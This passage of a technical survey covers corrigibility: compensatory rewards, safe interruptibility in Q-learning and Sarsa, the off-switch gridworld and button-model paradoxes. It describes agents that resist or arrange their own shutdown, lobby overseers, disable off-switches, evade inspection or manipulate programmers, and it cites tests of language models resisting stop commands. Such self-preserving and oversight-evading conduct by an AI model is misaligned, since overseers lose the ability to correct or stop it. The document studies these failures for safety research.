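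Errors in the payment grow in the same way. Suppose the payment uses an estimate of the value of R′ that is 5% higher than the value the robot plans with. At γ = 0.9 the estimate is 4.2 instead of 4, so the payment is 0.2 too small. At γ = 0.99 it is 42 instead of 40, so the payment is 2 too small. If the robot can block the change by giving up 0.5 in reward, it gains by doing so only at γ = 0.99. If the estimate is 5% too low, the payment is too large by the same amount, and at γ = 0.99 the robot would give up 0.5 to ensure the change happens.

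| γ | C | Gap from a 5% error | Value of a one-step delay | How far ahead blocking is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | never |
| 0.99 | 60 | 2 | 0.02 | about 140 steps |
| 0.999 | 600 | 20 | 0.02 | about 3,700 steps |

The fourth column shows why a higher discount factor is more dangerous when the robot can prevent the change for good than when it can only delay it. When the payment is too small, delaying the change by one step saves the robot only (1 − γ) times the gap. This is 0.02 at every discount factor in the table, so a robot that can only delay the change always has the same weak incentive. A robot that can prevent the change saves the whole gap, and the more patient it is, the earlier it has a reason to act.

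To keep the gap below 0.5, the designers would have to estimate the value of R′ to within 12.5% at γ = 0.9, 1.25% at 0.99 and 0.125% at 0.999. An error that raises the old and new values by the same amount cancels when one is subtracted from the other, but a mistake about how long the warehouse will stay open scales both values by the same factor and so changes C.

Repeated changes can increase the shortfall. If the robot moves to a new function at every step, and each new function is worth 40 but the payment is calculated as if it were worth 42, the shortfalls add up to 0.99 × 2/(1 − 0.99) = 198, nearly twice what R is worth. This requires the designers to overestimate each function when the robot adopts it and value it correctly by the time the robot drops it, which is possible because they will know least about a function when it is new. If they keep the same wrong estimate and switch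 the robot back and forth between R and R′, each error largely cancels the one before.

Designers also have to calculate the compensation with the agent's own discount factor. If the agent plans with 0.99 and the designers use 0.989, the agent receives 54.5 instead of 60. The timing of the compensation matters less. Armstrong's agent receives γC one step before the first reward under the new function, while Holtman's receives the whole of C along with that reward, and the two are worth the same. If designers gave the whole of C at the earlier time, the sorting robot would gain (1 − γ)C, which is 0.6 whatever the discount factor.

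In simulation, an agent given the wrong amount of compensation can try to influence when its reward function changes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps with γ = 0.9. People will eventually press a button that changes its reward function, and the agent can lobby them to press it earlier or later. For each step it lobbies, the agent builds one fewer petrol car and loses 2 units of reward. With the correct compensation, it doesn't lobby. In a version where the agent could also build a second assembly line, Holtman gave it only nine tenths of the correct compensation, and it briefly lobbied people to press the button later.

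Another faulty payment counted the last action before the press a second time, which gave the agent an unwanted bonus of 36 at the press. Discounting gave the agent a reason to collect this bonus early. At γ = 0.9, getting 36 one step sooner is worth an extra 3.6. The agent lobbied when one step of lobbying could bring the press forward by a whole step, but not when it could bring it forward by only half a step, worth 1.8. At γ = 0.99, a whole step would be worth only 0.36, so lobbying of this strength would not be worthwhile. With a bonus of fixed size, a more patient agent therefore has less reason to hurry the press, but just as much reason to make sure it happens eventually.

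Even rounding can matter when an agent is exactly indifferent. In the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding errors delayed the button press by one step in a few runs. The delay is harmless in a toy factory, but the two values in a payment grow as γ approaches 1, so the same relative precision leaves a larger absolute error.

A low discount factor keeps compensation small and gives an uncompensated agent less reason to prevent changes. Without compensation, the sorting robot would give up 0.5 now to stop a change up to 476 steps away at γ = 0.99, but only up to 23 steps away at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0 it would care only about its next reward and need no compensation, which is the case Hudson's design relies on. But the owners cannot choose γ only to keep compensation small, because γ also affects how the robot does its ordinary work. If the robot could give up 5 now for an improvement that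 adds 0.2 per step for ever, the improvement would be worth 20 at γ = 0.99 but only 2 at γ = 0.9, and at the lower value the robot would turn it down.

### Running without a discount

With γ = 1 and a fixed last step, a value can't exceed the number of steps left, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The sorting robot's compensation is 0.6 for each remaining step, so it is 60 with 100 steps to go and 6 with 10 to go. If the reward function changes at every step of a run of n steps, the sizes of the payments can add up to

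(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

which is 4,950 for 100 steps, while the expected total is at most 100. The payment and the agent's plans must also assume the same last step. If the designers calculate for 100 remaining steps and the robot expects only 90, it needs 54 but gets 60, and it has a reason to bring the change about.

The last step doesn't have to be fixed in advance. If the run has a 10% chance of ending after each step, an undiscounted reward t steps away is worth 0.9ᵗ times its full amount to the robot, because 0.9ᵗ is the chance that the run will last that long. All the calculations for γ = 0.9 then apply. The sum can still be infinite even if the run is certain to end. If the chance of its lasting at least t steps were 1/t, the run would be certain to end, but its expected length would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. A reward of 1 per step would then have an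 infinite value.

When there is no end and no discount, designers can have the agent maximise its average reward per step instead of the total. The average is finite if rewards are bounded, but a single compensating reward can't make the agent indifferent, because any finite amount spread over an endless run adds nothing to the average. The sorting robot would average 1 under R but 0.4 under R′, even if it received a one-time reward of a million at the change. To be indifferent, it would need an extra 0.6 at every later step. If R″, which gives 0.7 per step, came next, the designers would reduce this supplement to 0.3.

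An agent can also avoid infinite sums by planning only a limited number of steps ahead. The learning agent in Holtman's 2020 paper plans n steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. This keeps each calculation finite, provided the payment compares the two reward functions over the same n steps. Holtman proves that the agent then acts, within its limited view, as if its present reward function would never change.

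The condition about equal horizons is easy to overlook. Suppose the sorting robot looks 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.9. R is then worth about 6.5 and R′ about 2.6, so the right payment is 3.9. If the designers kept the payment of 6, which is correct for an endless run, the robot would gain 2.1 from the change. At γ = 0.99, the right payment is about 5.7 for 10 steps and 60 for an endless run, so the robot would gain more than 54 if the designers used the endless-run payment. Within a plan, the payments must also shrink as the steps run out, so a change that the robot foresees with three steps left needs a payment that covers three steps.

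### Changing the discount factor itself

An agent's discount factor is part of the objective it maximises, so an ordinary agent has a reason to resist changes to the discount factor. Both of Holtman's papers leave out such changes, and Armstrong's formula uses a single γ throughout.

Designers can extend the compensatory reward to this case, but the right amount depends on how the agent counts rewards that come after the change. Suppose the designers raise the sorting robot's γ from 0.9 to 0.99 and leave R at 1 per step. The robot can buy the improvement that costs 5 and adds 0.2 per step. Before the change it wouldn't buy the improvement, so its future is worth 10. After the change it will buy it.

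One kind of robot applies its old discount factor to all rewards, even those after the change. It values its later behaviour at 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, because by its present standard the improvement isn't worth making. Keeping it indifferent therefore requires adding 3 to its reward. Another kind of robot discounts later rewards with whichever factor is in force at the time, as the sorting robot already does with reward functions. It values its future after the change at 100 − 5 + 20 = 115, so keeping it indifferent requires deducting 105.

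Confusing the two would be a serious mistake. If the first robot suffered the deduction of 105, it would expect −98 with the change and 10 without it, so it would have a strong reason to prevent the change. If the second robot got the payment of 3, it would expect 118 with the change and have an equally strong reason to bring it about.

For the second kind of robot, the argument for repeated changes still works when each payment uses each reward function's own discount factor. The weight of a distant reward is the product of all the discount factors up to that point, and this product must shrink to zero. It does if no discount factor exceeds some fixed limit below 1. It isn't enough for each one to be below 1. If the designers raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99, then to 0.999, and so on at every step, even the most distant rewards would keep 89% of their weight, and a reward of 1 per step would again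 add up to infinity.

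## Interrupting an agent that is still learning

People often need to take control of a machine without changing its reward function. An operator may stop a robot, move it somewhere safer and hand back control. The override temporarily replaces only the agent's policy. But an agent that learns from rewards may also learn from the interruption, and start to avoid the places where it happens. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, states that interrupting an agent must not teach it to avoid later interruptions, and treats this as one part of corrigibility, the wider willingness to accept correction.

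*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. With these interruptions, an outdoor step earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designers specified the reward function correctly.

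### One formula for both kinds of change

Armstrong's general formula of 2017, from *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, covers such an override as well as a change of reward. If people want to move an agent from reward function R₀ and policy π₀ to R₁ and π₁, the payment is

C = V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will get. For the sorting robot that moved from 1 per step to 0.4, this gives the familiar 10 − 4 = 6. If the reward function stays at 1 per step but an override stops the robot for ten steps, the two values are 10 and 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5, so C is about 6.5. When both things change at once, the payment splits into two parts:

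C = [V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₀ | π₁)] + [V(R₀ | π₁) − V(R₁ | π₁)]

The left bracket compensates for the new policy and the right bracket for the new reward function.

A robot needs the compensatory reward of 6.5 only if its estimates take the override into account. Some learning algorithms produce estimates that don't depend on the policy the agent is following. For these algorithms, V(R₀ | π₀) and V(R₀ | π₁) are equal, so the compensatory reward for an override is zero.

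### What Q-learning and Sarsa record

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that differ in exactly this respect. Sarsa keeps the same kind of table of estimated rewards as Q-learning. Write Q(s, b) for the entry for action b in state s. Each update moves an entry part of the way towards a target, and the learning rate α fixes how far:

new Q(s, b) = (1 − α) · Q(s, b) + α · target

Let r be the reward for the step and s′ the state it leads to. Q-learning's target is r plus γ times the highest entry for s′, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) instead uses the entry for the action the agent takes in s′. Researchers call Sarsa on-policy and Q-learning off-policy, because Q-learning can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one.

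Suppose a robot enters a corridor, where it would normally drive on (action a, with a table value of 5), but a member of staff makes it stop (action a′, with a table value of 1). Entering the corridor brings no immediate reward, γ is 0.9, and α is 0.1. The table value for entering is currently 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

| | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, whether or not the robot has to stop | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
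| Sarsa, robot drives on | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sarsa, robot has to stop | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.14 |

If staff stop the robot half the time, and the values inside the corridor stay at 5 and 1, Sarsa's value for entering the corridor settles around 2.7, so a detour worth 4 looks better. The detour has the higher value whenever staff stop the robot more than about 14% of the time. The robot can learn to prefer the detour without any concept of staff or buttons, since it only records that the corridor yields low reward.

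The correction is the difference between the update Sarsa would have made without the override and the one it makes with it. The terms in Q(s, b) and r cancel, which leaves

αγ · [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 0.36, which brings 4.14 back to 4.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke derive the correction from the general formula by treating the updated entry as the agent's valuation. The 0.36 is added directly to the table entry. Designers who wanted to give it as a reward instead would have to give 3.6, since the update multiplies every reward by α. The correction is negative when the override does better than the robot would have done. Without that deduction, a robot using Sarsa would learn to drive into trouble so that someone would rescue it.

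Yudkowsky summarises the idea roughly as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. This matches the corridor example, where the entry stays at 4.5. But the correction replaces only the part of the target that the override changed, so the robot still learns from r if entering the corridor turns out to carry a penalty.

Orseau and Armstrong get the same effect without calculating a compensatory reward. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, samples an action for the next state s′ from the agent's own policy and uses it in the update target, even if an operator has forced a different action.

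### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong build the override into the agent instead of treating it as part of the world. After a history h, the agent follows the operators' policy with probability θ · I(h), and its own policy π otherwise. I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the agent should be interrupted, for example because a signal has arrived from a remote control. θ caps the probability that the agent obeys. Multiplied together, θ and I(h) give the probability that a button press takes effect, but neither is the probability that someone presses the button.

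As in the later work of El Mhamdi and colleagues, the ceiling starts below 1 so that the agent can still try every action. For an agent that also acts at random with probability ε, Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that leaves enough room. If n is the number of visits to a state so far, they set

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. With m actions to choose from, the chance of trying any given one is then at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and it follows that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank as fast as 1/n, the corresponding sum would be finite, and the agent might give up on an action after a few unlucky trials. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores one interruption in ten on its hundredth visit and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes it more obedient from the start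 but slows its exploration.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two hypothetical futures that start from the history the agent has reached at time t, after running with interruptions. Nobody interrupts the agent again in either future, but in one it follows its own policy π and in the other it follows the best possible policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any override policy, there is some θ rising to 1 for which the gap between the values of these two policies vanishes. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Because both futures start from the same history, the agent isn't penalized for a position that the operators put it in.

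An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives, including during interruptions, fails this test. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can get a reward of 0.9 and stay, or get 1 and move to the second state. There it could get 1 again, but at least half the time operators force it to take an action that gives 0. Without interruptions, moving to the second state is worth 2 and staying in the first is worth 1.8. With interruptions, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. The agent therefore stays in the first state forever and is never interrupted, but its behavior remains worth 0.2 less than the best it could do without interruptions.

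| Agent | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|
| Follows the best uninterrupted policy from the start | Yes, strong version |
| Follows the best policy given the interruptions | No, not even the weak version |
| Q-learning | Yes, strong version |
| Sarsa | No, not even the weak version |
| Safe Sarsa | Yes, strong version |
| A universal agent for computable, deterministic worlds | Yes, weak version |

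The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A constant rate, such as the 0.1 in the corridor, breaks the last condition, so the entries would keep fluctuating with chance outcomes.

The universal agent, designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in 2011, is a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. It acts optimally for the first world that fits its history in a list of all computable deterministic worlds, and sometimes explores at random. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often. With the original rate of exploration, θ would have to be 1 − 1/log(log t), so the agent would still ignore about 38% of interruptions after a million steps. Their version allows the 1/log t schedule that El Mhamdi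 and colleagues also use, which lowers this to about 7%.

They offer this agent as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent system would necessarily resist being switched off. It is one, but it plans as if its chosen actions always took effect, however often operators have overridden them. It resembles what Everitt and colleagues call the "ignorant" agent, which predicts the future as if its policy could not change. An equally capable planner that accounted for the override would behave like the agent that never leaves the first state.

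### Where the guarantee stops

All these theorems describe the limit of endless learning. They don't give a time by which the agent must be close to that limit, and the schedule lets it ignore the most interruptions early on, when a learning robot is most likely to need stopping. They also assume a fixed learning rule, and the framework doesn't cover an agent that can edit its own update rule or lower θ.

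A safely interruptible robot also learns nothing useful from being stopped. The warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain, and somebody will have to fetch it each time. This is right if the reward function is right and the rain is a problem only during training. If people keep stopping the robot because its reward function is wrong, it will repeat the same mistake as soon as they no longer intervene.

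Orseau and Armstrong also leave the problem of planned interruptions unsolved. They would like a robot to finish or secure its work before, for example, operators take over at two o'clock every night. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again does not prepare, and they suspect planned interruptions need a completely different solution.

They also asked whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021) answer part of this question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They study any rule that may replace the agent's chosen action with a different one, including rules that inspect the agent's policy first. An algorithm that tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, as evolution strategies do, finds the best policy given the modifications. This gives the agent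 an incentive to steer towards situations where overseers interfere less, for instance by hiding or disabling an off-switch, and to adopt a policy that gets past their inspection.

Their analysis also corrects the usual explanation of the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. Safe Sarsa is on-policy, since its target uses an action drawn from the agent's current policy, yet it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. An algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether its target uses the action the policy chose or the one that was executed.

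### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, reported the first well-known test on deep learning agents, which use neural networks instead of tables. The agent moves through a small grid, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing 1 per step. The path to the goal leads through a cell that interrupts the agent half the time, holding it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. An interrupted agent scores −100, so pressing the button is easily worth the few extra steps. The researchers wanted agents to ignore the button, and scored them only on episodes without an interruption.

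Two agents trained for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicts. The measured difference was only about 4 points, because the detour lowered the score by only that much.

Rainbow's result depended on which action's estimate the code updated. When the trap catches the agent, the trap replaces the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that Rainbow updated its estimate for "up". If it had updated the estimate for "left", it would have learned that moving left in that cell often leads nowhere. They also switched off a standard Rainbow feature that builds targets from the rewards of several consecutive steps. Such a target contains the results of actions the agent did not choose, so the standard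 version would presumably have been less indifferent.

Another of their grids shows a drawback of that indifference: an algorithm that ignores the operator's override also ignores damage to its own ability to act. In this grid, a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes it act at random nine times in ten, which delays it on the way to gold worth 50. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it values the next state as if it could still walk straight to the gold. When the researchers replaced its update rule with Sarsa's, it learned to avoid the flask.

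### Tests on newer systems

An interruption can harm an agent with a memory even when the agent has stopped learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone that steers through traffic with incomplete sensor data. The drone's neural network keeps a running summary of its observations. While a pilot or a safety system flies the drone, the summary keeps updating on manoeuvres that the network did not choose. After an override, the summary held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision rose once the network had control again. Giving the network separate information about interruptions helped. The best of three designs had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the ordinary network, and flew equally well when nobody interrupted it.

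Orseau and Armstrong's definition covers this failure because it requires the agent to behave well after any history the override produces. Their proofs for Q-learning meet this requirement by assuming that the agent visits every state infinitely often, which a drone trained only on its own flights does not do.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained deep agents for a property different from a Q-learner's indifference. Thorstad reports that they rewarded agents in gridworlds for being equally likely to bring about each available episode length, and for performing well at whichever length resulted. The agents came close to the best possible score on both counts. If a button can postpone shutdown and only two lengths are possible, an agent with a perfect score presses it half the time, whereas a safely interruptible agent would not go out of its way to press it.

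A language model usually receives an interruption as a message and has to decide whether to comply, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's override doesn't depend on the agent's decision. They also intended that only designated people could trigger it, for example with a digitally signed message. Tests by Biyani and colleagues show that current models have difficulty both with complying and with recognizing who is authorized to interrupt them. When the researchers hid a request to stop in files or query results that the model read during its work, with no signature to check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. In recorded sessions of developers at work, where a signature was available, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

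*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the command was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The article also notes that a model's resistance has an effect only if the surrounding program carries out what the model writes. Operators can therefore enforce a stop in that program, which is closer to overriding the model than to asking it to stop.

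None of these experiments interrupts a language model during training and then checks whether it has learned to avoid interruption, which is the question the theorems address. There is reason to expect that it would learn this. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which include A2C, and Leike and colleagues class these methods as not safely interruptible without modification. If training counts an interrupted task as a failure, the model has the same incentive that led A2C to press the button.

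## Which expectation to equalise, and the incentive to arrange a button press

Q-learning can ignore interruptions, but an agent that plans ahead and understands its button needs a correction to its goals. The correction should match what the agent would have got without the press, and the agent's designers have to decide what that means. It could mean the average over all the cases in which nobody presses the button, or what the agent would have got in this particular case if the press had failed. Matching the average over unpressed cases gives the agent a reason to arrange for its own button to be pressed.

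### A correction that depends on the first action

In the button model of Soares and colleagues, the agent takes a first action, a, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent takes a second action. A shutdown utility that the programmers fix in advance can balance the two outcomes only at the start. If the agent then wins a lottery, it has more to lose from a press, and if it suffers a loss, it may prefer to shut down. Soares and colleagues therefore let the correction depend on a. The combined utility U equals Uₙ, the normal function, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, U equals Uₛ + f(a), where Uₛ is the shutdown function and

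f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a]

The vertical bar means "given". The first term adds the utility the agent expects under Uₙ if the button is not pressed, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility it expects under Uₛ if the button is pressed, which removes its reason to cause a press.

The definition is not circular, even though the value of Uₛ after a press depends on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains f. By the time of the second action, a lies in the past and f(a) is a fixed number that adds the same amount to the value of every option. The agent therefore picks the option that maximises Uₛ, so the designers can work out the second action first and f(a) afterwards. The same reasoning proves Theorem 3: after a press, the agent acts like an agent that maximises Uₛ, so it shuts down.

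Theorem 4 covers the first action. Given a press, the agent expects

E[Uₛ | press; a] + E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a] = E[Uₙ | no press; a]

Given no press, it expects E[Uₙ | no press; a] by definition. Both cases are worth the same, so the probability of a press drops out, and

E[U; a] = E[Uₙ | no press; a]

The agent chooses whichever first action makes this quantity highest. In the earlier example of a manipulation that makes a press less likely, the agent now expects 10 from the default and 9 from the manipulation, so it chooses the default.

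Theorem 5 follows directly. The agent chooses the action a exactly as a Uₙ-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If nobody presses it, U equals Uₙ, and the agent goes on maximising Uₙ.

This is effective disbelief again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke proved their version only for events the agent cannot influence. An agent can influence both whether the button is pressed and which other events coincide with a press.

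### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues add a coin to the model. Uₙ gives 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent learns the result and whether the button is down at the same moment. The agent can either watch or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, the state of the button has nothing to do with the coin, and it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so

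E[Uₙ | no press; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units of normal utility to do so. The coin still lands tails half the time, and then the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and f(a) credits it with 10 for a result that never occurred. This is consistent with Theorem 4, under which the agent won't sacrifice any of E[Uₙ | no press; a] to change the probability of a press, because the arm increases that quantity by moving the bad results out of the unpressed cases.

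The distortion grows as the good result becomes less likely. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 1,000 is worth 0.001, but if the agent also builds a device that presses the button after every losing draw, the plan is worth 1,000 to it. The 2015 formula has this problem, but Armstrong's 2010 method avoids it by grouping worlds by their history. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, said the agent acts as if it had an "infinite improbability drive", a name Fallenstein credited to Yudkowsky.

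The agent also has an incentive to undo arrangements that press the button after good outcomes. If somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the unpressed cases are all tails, so the agent expects 0 and would give up almost 5 to remove the arm. Similarly, if the programmers tend to reach for the button whenever the agent gets something that Uₙ rates very highly, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. Since Uₙ may contain errors, those could be the times when the programmers ought to press. An agent that can't reach its own button might also commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that the programmers press the button for it.

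### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that the theory promotes "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, someone is managing the news if they avoid the doctor because sick people visit doctors, since staying at home does not make them healthier.

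The resemblance is not exact, because an ordinary evidential agent with the goal Uₙ would gain nothing from building the arm, which gives no evidence about how the coin will land. The problem comes from also conditioning on "no press". Once the arm exists, an unpressed button is perfect evidence of heads, and the agent rates its plan as if it were sure to receive that evidence.

Soares and colleagues suggest replacing the conditional expectation with a counterfactual one as a possible fix, but leave this for later work. The designers would then ask what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, rather than what happens in the cases where nobody presses it. If the coin lands tails and the arm jams, the coin still shows tails, so the counterfactual value is 0.

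### Comparing a press with a failed press

Armstrong's chance process on the wire gives this counterfactual a physical form, because it occasionally makes a press fail. When he wrote his rule as a single utility function, he defined the compensation for a change from u to v as

C = E(u | press, change fails) − E(v | press, change happens)

Both expectations are conditional on the button being pressed, whereas in the formula of Soares and colleagues the term for the old function is conditional on it not being pressed.

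As before, the v terms cancel. The agent's expected total for an action a becomes

P(no press | a) · E(u | no press; a) + P(press | a) · E(u | press, change fails; a)

With the arm in place, the coin lands heads half the time, nobody presses the button, and u is 10. The other half of the time, it lands tails and the arm presses the button. In the rare cases where the signal then fails, u is 0 because the coin landed tails. The compensation makes the cases where the signal gets through worth 0 as well. The arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so an agent would not build it if it had to give up anything to do so.

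| Cases the correction is based on | Watch | Arm presses on tails | Arm presses on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases without a press | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Failed presses | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A simpler repair might be to keep the formula of Soares and colleagues and recalculate it whenever the agent learns something. They note that a model with more steps needs a separate correction for every partial history. If the agent saw the coin before the press, the correction on tails would use only the unpressed tails cases, which are worth 0. But if the arm works perfectly, there are no unpressed tails cases, so the expectation is undefined. The chance process on the wire guarantees some failed presses to compare with.

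Recalculation also doesn't help if the agent sees nothing. A reader put such a case to Armstrong in a forum discussion. An AI builds a sub-agent and then goes to sleep permanently. The sub-agent will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, each amount equally likely, and can make one paperclip from each unit. The AI's utility function counts paperclips, so an honest sub-agent has an expected utility of 5.5. A button changes the AI's utility function to count staples instead. The AI could program the sub-agent to press this button and then make 42 staples whenever it gets 5 units or fewer.

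The sub-agent then leaves the button alone only when material is plentiful, and it makes 8 paperclips on average in those cases. If the compensation used that average, the plan would be worth

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8

and the AI would choose it over the honest sub-agent. Armstrong admitted that his definition had been loose and replied that the comparison must be with a press that failed. After a failed press, the sub-agent still has 5 units or fewer, so it makes 3 paperclips on average. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, no better than the honest one.

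The compensatory reward in Theorem 17 passes the coin test for a similar reason. Both of its values are calculated from the history at the moment of the change, so if the coin has landed tails by then, the old value is the value of continuing after tails.

### Rigged wires and bets on the signal

Armstrong's comparison works only if the agent can't influence the chance process. Fallenstein pointed out that otherwise the improbability drive moves from the button to the wire. In the coin example, the agent could ensure that the button is always pressed, and rig the wire so that the signal fails on heads and gets through on tails. The coin would then have landed heads in every case where a press failed, so the plan would be worth 10.

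Soares and colleagues observe that Armstrong's version still leads to bad gambles even if the agent can't reach the wire. As in the example of the guard with the detonator, the agent is willing to bet against the signal getting through. Fallenstein described a case in which the agent presses the button itself to make the bet. Suppose the agent owns assets worth 1 and meets a businessperson with assets worth 10. It proposes that the businessperson take its assets if the chance process lets signals through, and hand over the 10 if the process blocks them. Without a press, the agent weighs this bet at the true odds and turns it down. After a press, it plans as if the process were certain to block the signal, so the bet looks like a gain of 10. The agent therefore presses its own button, makes the bet and almost certainly loses everything.

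With the coin and the arm, the agent had a reason to press the button after bad luck. Comparing with failed presses removes that reason, but the agent can still expect to gain from a press if somebody will bet with it about the wire.

### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Arbital discusses several proposals that leave the two utility functions as they are and change how the agent weighs them. In the simplest, the agent gives the button a fixed probability, say 25%, whatever it really believes. It then rates an action a by

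0.75 · E[Uₙ | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[Uₛ | press; a]

Because the weights are fixed, the agent gains nothing merely by making a button press more or less likely. Unlike the agent described by Soares and colleagues, it also gives some weight to Uₛ before the button is pressed.

The expectations in this formula are still conditional, so the agent fails the coin test. If shutting down is worth the same whichever way the coin lands, building the arm raises the first expectation from 5 to 10 and the total by 3.75. Arbital's example is an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid then always misses whenever the button isn't pressed, so the agent acts as if it had cut the risk from 99% to 25%. By the same method, it would treat a lottery ticket as having a 75% chance of winning.

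An agent that combines the two functions without fixed weights might also press the button when an asteroid approaches, because a collision matters less to an agent that only has to shut down. Fixed weights prevent this because pressing the button no longer makes Uₛ count for more. The only remaining problem is the agent's false belief that the button can deflect an asteroid.

*Translation counterfactual*, a forum post, calls this approach the "evidential" counterfactual. In its example, the agent raises the probability of a press from 1/2 to 3/4 but plans as if it were still 1/2. The post traces the paradoxes to the lack of a true utility function behind this rule: no way of scoring complete courses of events would make an ordinary maximiser behave like this. Arbital adds that treating one probability as a special case could disrupt how the agent learns from evidence, or cause it to disagree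 with its own later plans.

### Looking for a stable action

A fixed weight may be far from the true probability of a button press. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that uses the correct weight. Under this rule, an action is stable if, for some probability q, it is the best action when the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at q, and taking it makes the actual probability q.

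The arm passes this test, which is a problem for the rule. For any q below 1, building the arm looks better than watching because it raises the value of the unpressed cases from 5 to 10. Once the agent builds it, the real probability of a press is 1/2. The arm still looks better with q set to 1/2, so building it is stable and watching is not.

With the asteroid, Arbital finds that no action may be stable. Suppose a strike is equally bad by both functions, and q starts at 10%. The agent does best to press if the asteroid strikes, because it then acts as if the risk were 10%. But this plan raises the real probability of a press to 99%. With q at 99%, the opposite plan looks best: press if the asteroid misses, and treat the risk as 1%. That plan lowers the real probability of a press to 1%, which makes the original plan look best again, and so on without end. (If only Uₙ counted the strike as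 bad, pressing after a strike would always look best, and it would be stable.)

The original proposal, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, avoids the endless cycle by letting the agent choose at random. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some distribution over actions is stable. For the asteroid, the agent can toss a fair coin between its two plans. The probability of a press is then 0.99/2 + 0.01/2 = 1/2, and neither plan looks better than the other. But the agent still treats the button as a way to steer asteroids, and it now acts as if the risk of a strike were 50% when the risk is really 99%.

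Taylor and Olah's own example has four actions. People will press the button if the agent makes 10 paperclips.

| Action | Does anyone press? | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. After either action that leaves the button up, the agent would have done better to make 10 paperclips, given that the button stayed up. After either action that leads to a press, it would have done better to shut down at once. The only stable choice is to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The button then goes down half the time, and the agent values each of the two actions at 5.

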